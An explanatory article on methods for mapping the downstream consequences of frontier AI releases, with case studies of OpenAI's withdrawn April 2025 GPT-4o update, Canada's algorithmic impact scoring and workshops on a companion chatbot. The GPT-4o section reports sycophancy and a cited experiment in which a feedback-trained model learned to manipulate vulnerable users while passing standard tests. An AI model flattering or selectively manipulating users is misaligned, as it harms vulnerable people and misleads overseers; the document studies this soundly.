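# Mapping the downstream consequences of frontier AI deployment decisions

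## What it means to map the consequences of releasing an AI model

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to make an AI model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, make this decision each time they finish a new one. They first test what the model can do, which is a separate question from how people, firms and governments will use it and what effects that use will have. Those uses and effects are the downstream consequences of the decision. An impact assessment is a document that records someone's judgement of the likely benefits and harms, either before the release or while the model is in use.

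Mapping consequences means recording how they affect one another rather than only listing them. Researchers in forecasting, engineering and statistics have developed several methods for this since the 1960s. A map can be coherent, meaning that its judgements do not contradict one another, and still be inaccurate. It can also predict well even if some of its arrows connect things that occur together without one causing the other.

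Mapping consequences is hard partly because of timing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after others have built it into applications and deployed them at scale.

### The options

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes seven levels of access to a model. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the levels in between, the public can use it through one particular app, programmers can build it into their own software through an interface (an API), or customers can adjust it by further training. At the open end, anybody can download the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, sometimes together with the training data and code.

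In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model, but the developer runs it on computers it controls, so it can monitor use, tighten safeguards and close accounts. Under restricted access, the developer keeps that control but admits only particular users, such as researchers it has vetted. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the broader idea of controlled interfaces, or "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and adds more in steps. It then has a chance to find malfunctions before everybody has the model, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), defenders can also monitor uptake at each step.

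A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take the model back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the files can keep using them and can train the safeguards away. Assessors therefore have to get the important judgements right before an open-weight release, whereas a developer can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model if the assessment proves wrong.

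The remaining option is to withhold the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

Developers also move a model from one release option to another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds that OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running them on a system with at least 64 AI chips, so most people who can download the weights cannot run them.

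The consequences of any of these choices depend on what would have happened otherwise. Withholding a model prevents less harm, for example, if a rival has already published a similar one. Many developers therefore estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to some baseline, but they disagree about which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models among those in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

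### Orders of consequence

Suppose a company releases a free assistant that writes job applications. A first-order consequence comes directly from the release. In this case, applicants send many more letters, all of them well written. A second-order consequence comes from a first-order one. Employers receive hundreds of letters they can no longer tell apart, so they stop reading them and rely on personal referrals. The third-order consequence is that people who know nobody in the trade find it harder to get an interview, though they were perhaps the people the assistant seemed most likely to help. The order counts steps from the release, not size, so a third-order consequence can matter more than everything before it.

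American technology assessors were tracing such chains by about 1970. Jones (1972), in *Generating Social Impact Scenarios*, describes work that the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, did for the Office of Science and Technology in the Executive Office of the President. One of his chains starts with the introduction of man-made fabrics. Cotton sales fall, Black field workers in the South lose their jobs and move to northern cities, welfare costs strain the city budgets, white residents leave for the suburbs, and the cities elect Black officials. Each link sounds plausible, but the chain leaves out other causes of the same changes, such as the mechanical cotton picker. Jones wanted fuller scenarios to include such reinforcing factors.

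### Six ways of assessing them

A checklist is a set of risks or questions that assessors go through one by one. For the application assistant, it might include privacy, bias and fraud. A checklist keeps assessors from forgetting the items on it, but it probably won't include the shift to referrals, and it gives them no particular reason to ask how one item affects another.

In a brainstorming session, people propose as many consequences as they can think of and leave criticism for later. They need no data and little training. Someone who has worked in recruitment might well think of the referral problem. But the group ends up with a list of ideas and no record of which ones lead to others.

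A futures wheel organizes the possible consequences of a change by how directly they follow from it. Participants write the change in the middle of a sheet, draw spokes to its primary consequences, and then draw spokes from each of those to secondary ones. The Millennium Project's *Futures Wheel* (2024), from an international network of futures researchers, describes the method as "a kind of structured brainstorming". A European Commission workshop guide includes third-order consequences as an additional step for groups interested in the long term. Because the basic wheel only grows outwards, it is poorly suited to showing that a consequence on one spoke weakens a consequence on another.

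A cross-impact matrix covers those sideways effects. Assessors list the same events along the rows and columns of a table and record in each cell how one event, if it happens, changes the likelihood of another. A computer can then work out what the judgements imply together. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) gives the number of cells for n events as n² − n, so 10 events require 90 judgements and 40 events require 1,560. Gordon writes that most studies include between 10 and 40 events.

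A causal map is a diagram in which each arrow represents a claim that changing one factor would change another. Most causal maps have no numbers. If employers ignore letters, applicants may send more of them to improve their odds, and the extra letters make employers less willing to read any. These two effects form a loop. Causal maps can include such loops, and they are often the most interesting part.

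A Bayesian network is a graph without loops. Each factor has a table of probabilities, with an entry for every combination of states of the factors that point to it. Software can combine the tables to compute the probability of any outcome, and recompute it when evidence about one factor comes in. To keep the loop between employers and applicants, an analyst has to split it into time steps, so that this year's letters affect next year's reading habits. People often read the arrows as causal because they look like those of a causal map, but the calculations work just as well when two factors move together only because of a common cause.

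Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010 on risk assessment techniques, rates all of these except the futures wheel, for which it has no entry.

| Method | Starting data | Expertise | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | none | low to moderate | qualitative | low |
| Checklist | high to develop, low to use | low to moderate | qualitative | low to medium |
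| Causal map | medium | moderate | qualitative | medium |
| Cross-impact analysis | low to high | moderate to high | quantitative | medium to high |
| Bayesian network | medium | high | quantitative | medium to high |

The methods in the lower rows take extra effort, which needs some justification. The obvious candidate is greater coherence, though "coherence" has several meanings.

### Four senses of "coherent"

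In its narrowest sense, coherence is a matter of probabilities that fit together. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that B happens in those cases where A happens. Let A be "most applicants use the assistant within a year" and B "most large employers stop reading application letters". A team writes down three figures:

- P(A) = 0.6
- P(B given A) = 0.7
- P(B) = 0.3

Each looks reasonable, but they cannot all be right. Picture 100 possible futures. Applicants take up the assistant in 60 of them, and in 70% of those 60, which is 42, employers stop reading letters. So B happens in at least 42 futures out of 100, before anyone counts the futures in which employers stop reading for some other reason. In symbols:

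P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) ≥ 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The team estimated P(B) at 0.3. Gordon uses the same equation to derive limits on a conditional probability. The upper limit is P(B) divided by P(A), or 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the team's 0.7 is above it. To make the estimates consistent, the team could lower the 0.7 to 0.5, raise P(B) to at least 0.42, cut P(A) to about 0.43, or change all three by smaller amounts. Gordon leaves the choice to the participants and regards what they learn in making it as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

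Another possibility is that the person who supplied the 0.3 was imagining a world in which the assistant does not catch on. In that case, 0.3 is P(B given not A), the estimates don't conflict, and P(B) is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Some cross-impact studies ask experts to judge each event as if the others had not occurred. The consistency check makes sense only if the experts allowed for the possibility of the other events, so a team has to agree on what its numbers mean before it looks for contradictions.

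An assessment can contradict itself even if it uses no probabilities. If one chapter assumes that employers have stopped relying on letters and another assumes that they are buying software to score them, the two assumptions are incompatible, or at least need explaining. Cross-impact balance (CIB) is a method for finding sets of assumptions that can hold together. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts choose the main factors, called descriptors, give each one a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits the others. The method then identifies the self-consistent combinations.

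People also call an assessment coherent when they can trace its reasoning. For each link in his most detailed example, which starts from a higher retirement age for federal civil servants, Jones judged the effect's probability, direction, strength and timing. He did this so that other analysts could dispute a single judgement without having to accept or reject the whole scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly recommends that risk registers, the files in which organisations keep their identified risks, document their scope, assumptions, methods and every change between versions.

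A more ambitious standard is to cover every consequence. Louis Mayo, whom Jones quotes, wrote in 1970 that technology assessment was meant to identify all the social impacts of an application. No method can guarantee that. Jones's retirement example has eleven links, and he thought a realistic scenario might need 50, 100 or more. Gordon warns that any influence analysts leave out of their set of events is missing from the whole cross-impact study. A long taxonomy of risks can also look complete when nobody has the data to tell whether it is, as the governance researchers Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett pointed out in 2023.

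Strictly speaking, only contradictions between probabilities or between assumptions are failures of coherence. Traceability and coverage are separate strengths, and pursuing them can make coherence harder to maintain. For example, a team that adds twenty events to its matrix improves its coverage but also creates hundreds of new chances to contradict itself.

A coherent assessment can still be wrong. The team might settle on P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.5, which are consistent with each other. Another team's estimates of P(A) = 0.05, P(B given A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.02 are just as coherent, but the two teams cannot both be right about the job market. A contradiction does prove that at least one judgement is mistaken. Finding one requires no outside evidence, so the check is useful before a release, when little evidence is available.

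### Use in AI so far

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in May of that year and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, company researchers and government officials. It lists forecasting AI's effects on society among the central goals of risk assessment and describes this work as greatly under-emphasised in current research. One reason it gives is that downstream consequences are diffuse and systemic, so nobody can characterise them with high confidence. It also notes that structured analytical techniques, which engineers and analysts use in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and aircraft flight control, are not yet widely used to assess AI risks.

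Risk managers in other fields compare options using cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that test each option against many plausible futures. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, these techniques remain largely untested for deciding whether to deploy, delay or restrict a frontier AI model.

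## Release checklists and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them too readily, sycophancy. The update had gone through the company's usual release checks. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations OpenAI published. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

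### What OpenAI checked

For updates of this kind, engineers separately test many small training changes, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. OpenAI describes four main kinds of evaluation.

| Check | What OpenAI measured | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on sets of test prompts for maths, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
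| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some found it slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tests whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks people to attack the models to find weaknesses.

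None of the release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Other staff were researching emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added their work to the release process. According to OpenAI, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. The company weighed their unease against the good scores and the A/B test results, and decided to launch the update.

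Employees gave a somewhat different account to the New York Times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version than to the other candidates. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and validate people. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had noticed the problem before the launch and gave it too little weight.

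The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also had the fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A comparison between old and new versions can miss a fault that the old version already has.

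### Did the changes do harm in combination?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had "looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

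An example with invented numbers shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose that training initially favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 3 points, and that each of two changes gives the flattering reply 2 extra points. The honest reply still wins by 1 point if either change is made alone, but the flattering reply wins by 1 if both are made. Engineers who tested the changes separately and examined only which reply came out ahead would have passed each change.

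A simpler explanation is that a single change caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced it to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, and OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first post. To separate the two explanations, engineers would have to compare versions of the update that each leave out one change. OpenAI included no such comparison in either post, so an interaction between the changes is plausible but unproven.

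However, OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so a sycophancy test at that stage might have exposed the fault whichever explanation is right. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. The most direct remedy was therefore to add a sycophancy test to the release checklist.

### The feedback loop

A release checklist does not capture how user approval fed back into the model. Users gave thumbs-up ratings to replies they liked, including replies that agreed with them. OpenAI trained the model partly on those ratings, and the model became more agreeable. More agreeable replies could then get more thumbs-up ratings, adding to the same training signal. Users who felt understood might also come to rely on the model, use it more, and supply more ratings.

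User approval also influenced the release decision. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training and then counted such ratings in the A/B test. Good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the update served people well, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn them. A causal map would have one arrow from user approval to training and another from user approval to the launch decision. Someone looking at the map might have asked for a measure of quality that did not depend on approval.

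Later experiments support the claim that people approve more of replies that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, about half of them read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply to an invented personal conflict. In the second, the rest discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. In both experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again than those who received non-sycophantic ones. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. But the experiments measured stated intentions after a single reply or conversation, so they are weak evidence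 about dependence over months.

Before the April update, there was already experimental evidence that training a model for user approval can lead it to agree with users in harmful ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, it learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved normally with everyone else.

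Williams and colleagues also ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on their manipulative models, which often scored no worse than before training. A new checklist item can therefore falsely reassure developers if it averages over ordinary conversations. However, the researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful replies could win their approval. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

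### Would a map have revealed it beforehand?

In early April 2025, OpenAI's staff had enough information to draw the feedback loop. The Williams experiment was five months old. The company had discussed emotional reliance in GPT-4o's safety documentation in August 2024. It had also run a month-long study of 981 people with MIT researchers, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That result alone cannot establish that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may also use chatbots more. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

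Anyone drawing the map today knows which four or five factors to include, but a team in April 2025 would have started with dozens, including speed, accuracy, memory, price and competitors' products. It would probably have found several worrying loops. Flattery also irritates some people, who then give the model a thumbs-down, so the team would have had to include that opposing effect too. Without numbers on the map, the team could not have known which effect would be stronger. Both appeared in practice, as the A/B testers liked the update and the most vocal users hated it as soon as it was public.

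So a map could probably have revealed the loop, but not that this update would set it off. It would have been useful for raising the questions of whether flattery and approval were rising together and whether the A/B test could distinguish between them. The company would still have had to act on the answers, and it launched the update despite its own testers' unease.

### Signs on a public forum

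Evidence of growing reliance was also available outside the company. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb faster around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

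The researchers then asked when somebody could have noticed the rise in posts about therapy. They built a monitor that sorts posts into topics and raises an alarm if a chosen topic becomes significantly more common than before. Run on the old posts in chronological order, it would have raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before sycophancy in GPT-4o became a public controversy and before *Rolling Stone* published the earliest report the researchers know of about psychosis linked to ChatGPT. A few outlets were already covering AI therapy by late 2024, mostly through personal stories.

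Dai and colleagues ran the monitor retrospectively, and its success depended on choices that would have been harder to make at the time. When they used the topics it had learned by March 2023, it raised no therapy alarm. Reddit users are also younger, more male and more educated than the general public, and what they post about can change without a change in their behavior. The researchers do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the trend. Still, a map made before release could have used such a monitor to check whether reliance was growing.

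Withdrawing a hosted model may also hurt people who have become attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Among 1,332 posts on the forum with complaints about GPT-5 in the following week, at least 30.5% involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's economists had classified only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues.

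### Adding up the answers: Canada's assessment

OpenAI's checks produced several results, which managers then had to weigh against each other. A scored checklist sets the weights in advance. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete one when they automate administrative decisions, such as those on benefits or work permits. Officials publish the questions and the results, so anyone can see how the scoring works, although the checklist's designers did not intend it for chatbot releases.

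The current version of the assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains their wording. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the algorithm will continue to learn as people use it. For others, officials tick everything that applies or choose a point on a scale, such as from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" on health and well-being. Officials explain many of their choices in free text.

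Each scored answer carries a fixed number of points. In an example from the tool's source code, the Government of Canada gives "Yes" 3 points and "No" none. The points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 of those points, and questions about impact up to 52. The mitigation questions have a separate maximum of 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the attainable mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing.

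The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

- Level I, little to no impact: 0–25%
- Level II, moderate impact: 26–50%
- Level III, high impact: 51–75%
- Level IV, very high impact: 76–100%

A project with 90 raw points (53%) is at Level III. If it has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5 (45%) and moves it to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III. The level affects how much outside review and human involvement the project needs. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance model give it 30 raw points under an older version of the assessment, placing it at Level I, which required no peer review.

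The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is a weakness because a risk that nobody has studied can look the same as one that has been ruled out. For a new technology, that could apply to many of the most important questions.

### Two risks that worsen each other

Suppose a department answers yes to the question about continued learning and reports a high impact on health, and each answer is worth 3 points. A system that keeps learning but only sorts office mail can drift without doing much harm. A fixed system that decides which veterans receive counselling first can do serious harm, but testers can examine it thoroughly before launch. If the counselling system also keeps learning, it may change after the tests and start moving people in crisis down the queue.

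| Keeps learning | High health impact | Points | Harm (invented scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 12 |

Let L be 1 if the system keeps learning and 0 if it does not, and let H be 1 if the health impact is high and 0 if it is not. The checklist computes 3L + 3H, but the harm in the last column is 3L + 3H + 6LH, where the last term is zero unless both conditions hold. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the two middle rows require each weight to be 3, while the last row requires them to add up to 12. Adding fixed points for each answer cannot account for the way the effect of one answer depends on the other.

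The impact levels help only by accident. Six extra points, or 3.6% of the maximum, might push a project over a boundary, but two unrelated risks worth 3 points each would have the same effect. The designers could add a question about the combination, much as Canada's questionnaire asks departments with a learning algorithm whether they can monitor its changes. But 65 questions form 2,080 pairs, before counting groups of three, so the designers would need to know in advance which pairs matter. They could use a cross-impact matrix or a causal map to find them.

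### Why organisations still use checklists

A checklist takes little effort to use once it is written. Canadian departments complete theirs at the start of the design phase and again before the system is used, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Because the questions stay largely the same, a reader can compare versions and ask why an answer changed. A new map drawn by a different group may include different factors, which makes such comparisons harder.

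Outsiders can also inspect the answers. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published Canadian assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. They were immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source on the automated systems that affected his clients. One supporting document helped him and other lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin influenced how a system sorted applicants. Kaye also warns that people can misread a single score as a more exact measure of risk than it is.

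In *A guide for policy-makers*, experts from the International Science Council (ISC), a worldwide organisation of scientific bodies, argue that better decisions are more likely if people consider every domain, even if they quickly dismiss some as irrelevant. Their checklist covers over-reliance, mental health and emotional relationships. OpenAI had no release test for over-reliance or emotional relationships in April 2025, so a manager working through the ISC list would have had to think about them. However, the checklist puts the three topics in separate rows and doesn't connect them to how a developer trains its model. The ISC acknowledges that some consequences, such as those of disinformation, extend across several categories.

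Checklists also go out of date. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. It lists the harms users described, including kinds that existing expert lists lacked. Organisations can add these harms to their checklists, but usually only after some people have experienced them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by extending its checks. In May 2025 it said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good. For some releases it planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model early and give direct feedback. Both the alpha phase and the greater weight on testers' impressions could help the company find problems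 that its checklist doesn't cover.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies not involving suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It had already reported that GPT-5 gave inadequate responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

These tests address what the model writes. The company still had an interest in having people return, which is a separate part of the loop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

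## Brainstorming and consequence chains in workshops on a companion chatbot

In June and July 2025, small teams in Cambridge, Oxford and London brainstormed how a companion chatbot would affect its users and society. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports the experiment, which compared three ways of running such a session, with and without an AI assistant. One was the futures wheel, in which participants follow chains of consequences, so the experiment offers some evidence on whether this works better than making a list.

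The researchers first held five workshops with 28 people to design the assistant, then ten more with 54 people to evaluate it. Each team had four to seven members and worked for an hour and 45 minutes, imagining it was part of the company developing the system. Six of the ten evaluation teams assessed Salieri, a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. The other four assessed ArcLight, a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

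Free-form teams started with a blank canvas and wrote down whatever occurred to them. Each empathy-mapping team chose two imagined people, one they could relate to and one they could not, and filled in what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. The remaining teams drew a futures wheel. All the teams then marked each idea as a benefit, a risk or neutral, grouped the ideas and proposed mitigations for the risks.

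The researchers had chosen the two structured methods from a list of 30. They rejected cross-impact analysis because they thought it suited narrow, specific contexts, so the experiment did not test it.

### Why groups brainstorm badly

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing the ideas of real groups with the pooled ideas, minus duplicates, of the same number of people working separately. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

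Group members may hold back because they fear criticism or because they leave the work to others. Diehl and Stroebe found that having to take turns speaking mattered more. They gave teams of four students 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment, and put the students in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas |
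|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, even when the students could not hear anyone else's ideas. Each condition had only three teams, but the difference is large. Lack of time doesn't explain it, since the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that waiting interferes with people's thinking. It also reports that other people's ideas can be stimulating, and that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones.

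Govers and colleagues cite these problems as a reason to use structured methods, but every team in their workshops talked in one room, with one member typing notes and operating any AI tool. No condition had people working alone, so nobody knows whether pooling five separate lists would have beaten all three methods. The European Commission guide to the futures wheel avoids some of the waiting. Each participant adds one or two second-order impacts for each selected first-order impact, and the group then spends 20 minutes making sure everyone understands them.

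### Drawing a futures wheel

In the chatbot workshops, the procedure went as follows:

1. The team wrote "Chatbot companions will become mainstream" in the middle of an online whiteboard.
2. Members asked what would happen next if this occurred. They added a consequence to the first ring only if everyone found it plausible.
3. They took each first-ring consequence and asked what would happen next if that one occurred. The answers everyone accepted formed the second ring.
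4. They did the same with the second ring to obtain a third.
5. Only then did they mark each consequence as positive, negative or neutral, add related benefits and risks, and look for mitigations.

The requirement that everyone agree is called the rule of unanimity. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, attributes it to Peter Wagschal, who argued in 1981 that without some restriction a group soon reaches consequences too speculative to be useful. Glenn, who invented the wheel as a student in 1971, also describes a faster version in which the group writes everything down first and edits the wheel afterwards.

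Requiring unanimity lets any member veto an idea. Suppose one team member has worked with bereaved people and expects users to grieve if the company discontinues their companion. If a colleague finds that far-fetched, the idea stays off the wheel, although the complaints after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o suggest it would have been a good one. The team also misses any second-order consequences it might have found by following that idea.

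A group's background affects what it proposes. Glenn noticed that economists tended to think of economic effects, so he developed a second version of the wheel in which the group must consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture and the environment.

Glenn warns that a wheel can make people believe they have found causes when they have found only correlations. Users originally asked what necessarily went with an event, and asking about its impacts became common later. A wheel can also contain contradictions, which the team has to notice for itself. One wheel that the futurist David Snyder drew with the US National Security Agency included both "more control" and "less control" as second-order consequences, each following from a different first-order consequence. Glenn regards this contradiction as a possible strength because it drew attention to an open question about how managers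 would react.

### How the raters scored the ideas

Govers and colleagues recruited 90 raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The raters used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. Five of them scored each benefit, risk and mitigation. For a risk, they judged:

- plausibility, whether it could arise from the described system (1–5)
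- probability, how likely it was to occur (1–7)
- severity (1–5)
- uniqueness to this use of AI, and novelty (1–3 each)
- engagement, how easy it was to engage with or apply (1–5)

The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall score of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But raters can agree and still be wrong, especially about the future. The researchers did not check the predictions against later events, and their screening did not require raters to know anything about loneliness or transplant medicine.

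The experiment also cannot show which method produces a coherent assessment, only which produces ideas that outsiders find credible. Raters judged each idea separately, so a team that predicted both more and less loneliness could have scored well on both predictions.

### Did the structured methods win?

Govers and colleagues write that the chatbot workshops showed "a clear advantage for structured methods over the baseline", and on that ground they left free-form brainstorming out of the medical workshops. Their appendix breaks the scores down by method. These are the figures for risks:

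| System | Method | Plausibility | Severity | Number of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Free-form | 3.72 | 3.34 | 67 |
| Chatbot | Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 3.40 | 33 |
| Chatbot | Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 3.44 | 50 |
| Chatbot | Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 3.46 | 28 |
| Chatbot | Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 3.61 | 78 |
| Medical | Wheel, first ring | 3.79 | 3.95 | 14 |
| Medical | Wheel, second ring | 3.68 | 3.88 | 14 |
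| Medical | Wheel, third ring | 2.72 | 3.52 | 6 |
| Medical | Empathy mapping | 3.71 | 3.30 | 54 |

For the chatbot, risks from empathy mapping scored higher than those from free-form brainstorming on both plausibility and severity. The wheel's risks did not score higher than the free-form ones on plausibility in any ring, and all 111 averaged about 3.53, against 3.72 for free-form. The wheel's risks scored about a tenth of a point higher on severity.

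The wheel yielded more chatbot risks than the other methods. The appendix labels its risk counts as averages per workshop, but the medical counts match the totals for all four workshops. The chatbot counts add up to 256, which is 80 more than the six evaluation workshops produced, so they probably include the five design workshops. If so, the free-form risks come from three sessions and the others from four sessions each, which gives about 28 risks per session for the wheel, 22 for free-form and 20 for empathy mapping. In the medical workshops, however, empathy mapping produced more risks than the wheel, with 54 against 34.

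Even the success of empathy mapping may be partly due to the participants' expertise. According to the demographic table, eight of the nine people who used empathy mapping in the chatbot evaluation were AI experts, compared with four of nine on the wheel teams and four of eleven on the free-form teams. The evaluation included only one team for each combination of system, method and AI assistance, and the analysis of the scores accounted for the method and the assistant but not the teams' expertise.

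Empathy mapping also lost its lead in the medical workshops, where the risks participants found with it were about as plausible as those in the wheel's first two rings and considerably less severe. So the appendix gives moderate support to the claim that empathy mapping beat the baseline for one chatbot, and little support to the claim that the wheel did. A team looking for the most serious harms of the kidney system might reasonably have preferred the wheel.

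### Why plausibility may fall along a chain

In both wheels, the consequences became less plausible towards the outside. Some of this decline is expected even if every link is sound, because a consequence three steps away depends on all three steps happening.

Take a chain that starts with companion chatbots becoming mainstream. Suppose there is a 70% chance that many users then spend fewer evenings with other people. If they do, there is a 50% chance that local clubs lose a lot of members, and if that happens, a 40% chance that towns close community centres. The probability of the whole chain is

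0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

A team could unanimously accept each link as plausible and end up with a third-order consequence that has a 14% chance of arising through that chain. The total chance that community centres close is higher, since towns may also close them to save money, but the chatbot would not have caused those closures.

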